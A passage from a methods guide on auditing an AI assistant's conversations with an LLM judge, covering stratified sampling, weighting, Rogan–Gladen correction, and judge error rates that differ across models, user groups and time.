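Splitting the unflagged conversations further can help a little. If the judge gives scores, the auditor can sample more heavily from conversations that score just below the cutoff. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this kind of design with models' stated confidence and points out that the confidence scores don't need to be accurate. The estimate is valid as long as the auditor samples at random within each group and weights the groups by size. Suppose half of the 4,000 missed cases are among the 35,000 conversations just below the cutoff. Treating those 35,000 as a third group would lower the standard error to 0.25 points, compared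 with 0.28 for the best possible design with two groups.

Relying too heavily on risk scores when sampling can make a prevalence estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues use an existing safety model to pick content that is more likely to break a policy, then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In production, this raised the share of violations in their samples by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation where they relied on the scores much more heavily, the interval became 2.9 times as wide, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

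### Sampling choices that distort the result

An auditor who samples by the judge's labels has to weight the sample to match the full set before calculating error rates. Suppose coders find 123 true cases among 500 flagged conversations and 2 among 500 unflagged ones. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 130 in the full set, and each unflagged one represents 1,870.

| | Without weights | With weights |
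|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 123 of 125, or 98% | 15,990 of 19,730, or 81% |
| Specificity | 498 of 875, or 57% | 931,260 of 980,270, or 95% |

Without weights, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 98% because the auditor's sample underrepresents conversations the judge did not flag. Putting the unweighted figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of −66%. That error would be hard to overlook, but the inflated sensitivity might go into a report unchallenged. Precision needs no weights because it concerns only flagged conversations. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which also checked a judge on samples chosen by the judge's verdicts, leaves out overall accuracy because that figure would mostly reflect how the sample was drawn.

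Adding known true cases to the calibration set causes a different problem. If half of the set consists of true cases, coders find 50% and the judge flags 42.5%, so the basic prediction-powered estimate is

$$50\% + (6.5\% - 42.5\%) = 14\%$$

The method assumes a random calibration set, and this one isn't random. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 2%, because it uses only the judge's error rates, which don't depend on how many true cases the set contains. In simulations in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points when the calibration set had the wrong share of positive cases, while the bias of the paper's method reached 14 points in either direction. But the correction requires the added cases to be as hard to detect as real ones, and seeded cases may not be.

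Auditors may also want to label conversations in batches and stop when the interval is narrow enough, but an ordinary 95% interval assumes that the sample size doesn't depend on the results so far. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks. In a test on news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and a 10-point interval would be too wide to be useful for a rate near 2%.

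### How well the published intervals hold up

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 200 calibration labels and true rates from 0% to 100%. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw flag rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena data, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

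Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on human votes, with about 45 calibration labels for each pair of chatbots. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value close to 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide, at 76 to 96 points, that they always contained the true value but were almost uninformative.

In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the true rate was never below 10%. An auditor who expects 2% should therefore first simulate the planned design with that prevalence and a range of plausible error rates. The auditor can then check how often the intervals contain the true rate set in the simulation. All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so none can correct for low expectations that the coders share.

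### Error rates that differ between models

Because the Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the judge's error rates, an auditor could measure them on one assistant and reuse them for others without paying for new labels. The invented tone test shows the danger. When every reply became warm, the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.70, its specificity rose to 0.98, and it flagged 3.36% of conversations. With the old error rates, the corrected prevalence for the new version is

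$$\frac{0.0336 + 0.95 - 1}{0.75} = -2.2\%$$

Software often replaces negative estimates with zero, so the developer might announce that the problem has disappeared. Using the new version's own error rates gives an estimate of 2%, the same as before.

Reused calibrations have failed in this way on real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but a judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those marks with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction made a wrong conclusion worse, and the interval still excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3, with a $J$ of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Measuring the judge's error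 rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval, which ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them. A clear difference means the auditor shouldn't share a calibration, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 about 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

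*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested correcting results for one AI agent with the judge's error rates measured on another. This increased the average error of a comparison from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In 58.3% of 180 comparisons, the corrected result was further from the truth than the raw one. The size of the increase in average error is uncertain, and one of the paper's two intervals for it barely includes zero.

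### Error rates that differ between users

The same problem affects comparisons between languages or groups of users. In the invented examples below, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for English-speaking users, and the auditor applies those rates to everyone.

| Users | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
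| English speakers | 2% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Portuguese speakers | 2% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| English speakers without degrees | 4% | 0.425 | 0.95 | 6.5% | 2.0% |

A slightly lower specificity in Portuguese makes the framing look three times as common there. For users without degrees, the judge misses so many cases that a doubled rate doesn't show up in the results. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each group avoids both mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for any feature that affects the judge, such as the length of a reply, and then combining the results. Each group needs about as many labels as the whole audit did. An auditor who can get enough labels for only two groups should publish a comparison of only those two.

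### Forms that the judge never flags

No formula can recover the prevalence of a form of framing that the judge never detects. Suppose a fifth of the true cases are omissions, and the judge flags none of them. If it also never applies the omission label by mistake, its flag rate for omissions is 0, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. An auditor would have the same problem with Zhang and colleagues' check on an ordering assistant, which caught none of one batch of defects.

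The overall rate can still be right if the coders' sample includes omissions in their real proportion, because the judge's average sensitivity then accounts for them. If the sample contains none, the judge might appear to find every true case. With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected prevalence would be 1.6%, and the auditor would have no sign that a fifth of the cases were missing. The auditor can estimate the rate of omissions only by having people read unflagged conversations.

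### Repeated users and changes over time

Conversations by the same user tend to resemble each other. The machine repairer might ask about her degree on five evenings and get an answer about the certificate each time. If a random sample of 1,000 conversations comes from 200 users with five each, and the labels within a user have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the estimated rate is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$ times what it would be if the conversations were independent. The estimate is then only as precise as one from about 455 independent conversations, and the standard error from human labels alone rises from 0.44 to 0.66 points. The auditor can allow for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole users from the data and measuring how much the estimate varies.

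The share of conversations also doesn't determine how many people are affected. Suppose 100,000 users have ten conversations each. The 20,000 true cases could involve as few as 2,000 users or as many as 20,000, which is 2% to 20% of all users. Counting users with at least one flag wouldn't give the auditor the right figure, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations would flag 40% of unaffected users at least once in ten conversations. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then items for each user, but leave the details to later work. Coders could read every conversation from a small sample of users.

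A new judge needs its own calibration. If it flags 8% of the same conversations, correcting with the old judge's error rates would give a prevalence of 4%, double the earlier estimate. If human review finds that the new judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.937, correcting with those rates gives 2% again. Differences of this size occur in practice. In one policy area at Pinterest, sensitivity ranged from 14 points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above, depending on the model.

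A judge's error rates can also drift even when the judge itself stays the same, so Dobi and colleagues send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and retest the judge on expert-labelled examples. When the measured rate jumps, they relabel the same items and have experts check those that most affect the rate before accepting the change as real. False flags inflate the measured rate of rare content, so an unexplained rise is especially suspect.

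### Evidence for each use

| Use | Evidence needed | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases for human review | Human labels on a random sample of flags, to measure precision. Seeded cases for each form, to show which ones reviewers won't see. | How many flags are correct, with no claim about how common the framing is |
| Comparing two model versions | The same requests sent to both versions, the same judge, and separate human labels for each version. The tone test repeated on the new version's style. | A difference with an interval, or that the data can't show one |
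| Publishing a prevalence figure | Human labels on random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, including any that a screener dropped, weighted to match the full set. | A rate with an interval, for the population and dates sampled |

Comparing two versions can require more labels than publishing a single rate. Suppose the true rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and people label 1,000 conversations for each version, half of which the judge flagged. The difference then has a standard error of 0.40 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the improvement from chance. People would need to label about 5,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same requests for both versions should reduce that number somewhat.

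A report should state:

- What the auditor counted (replies, conversations or users), where the conversations came from, the dates, and anything excluded.
- The codebook, with the number of borderline cases and the range of rates that results from counting them either way.
- The judge's model version, prompt and cutoff, whether there was a screener, and every change during the scan.
- The raw flag rate beside the corrected rate, and the name of the correction.
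- How the auditor chose the human-labelled conversations, how many were flagged and unflagged, and the weights.
- The counts for each combination of human and judge label, with sensitivity and specificity for each form, model and user group compared.
- Agreement between the human coders, such as kappa.
- A confidence interval, and whether it allows for the limited number of human labels, repeated users and variation when the judge is rerun.
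- Forms of the framing that the judge missed entirely or that the coders' sample was too small to measure.

Fiedler adds that when these figures look bad, the auditor should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. In the running example, if people labelled only 200 harmless conversations and the auditor relied on the Rogan–Gladen correction, the auditor could say that the true rate is probably below about 6%, but could not report 2% as the headline figure.
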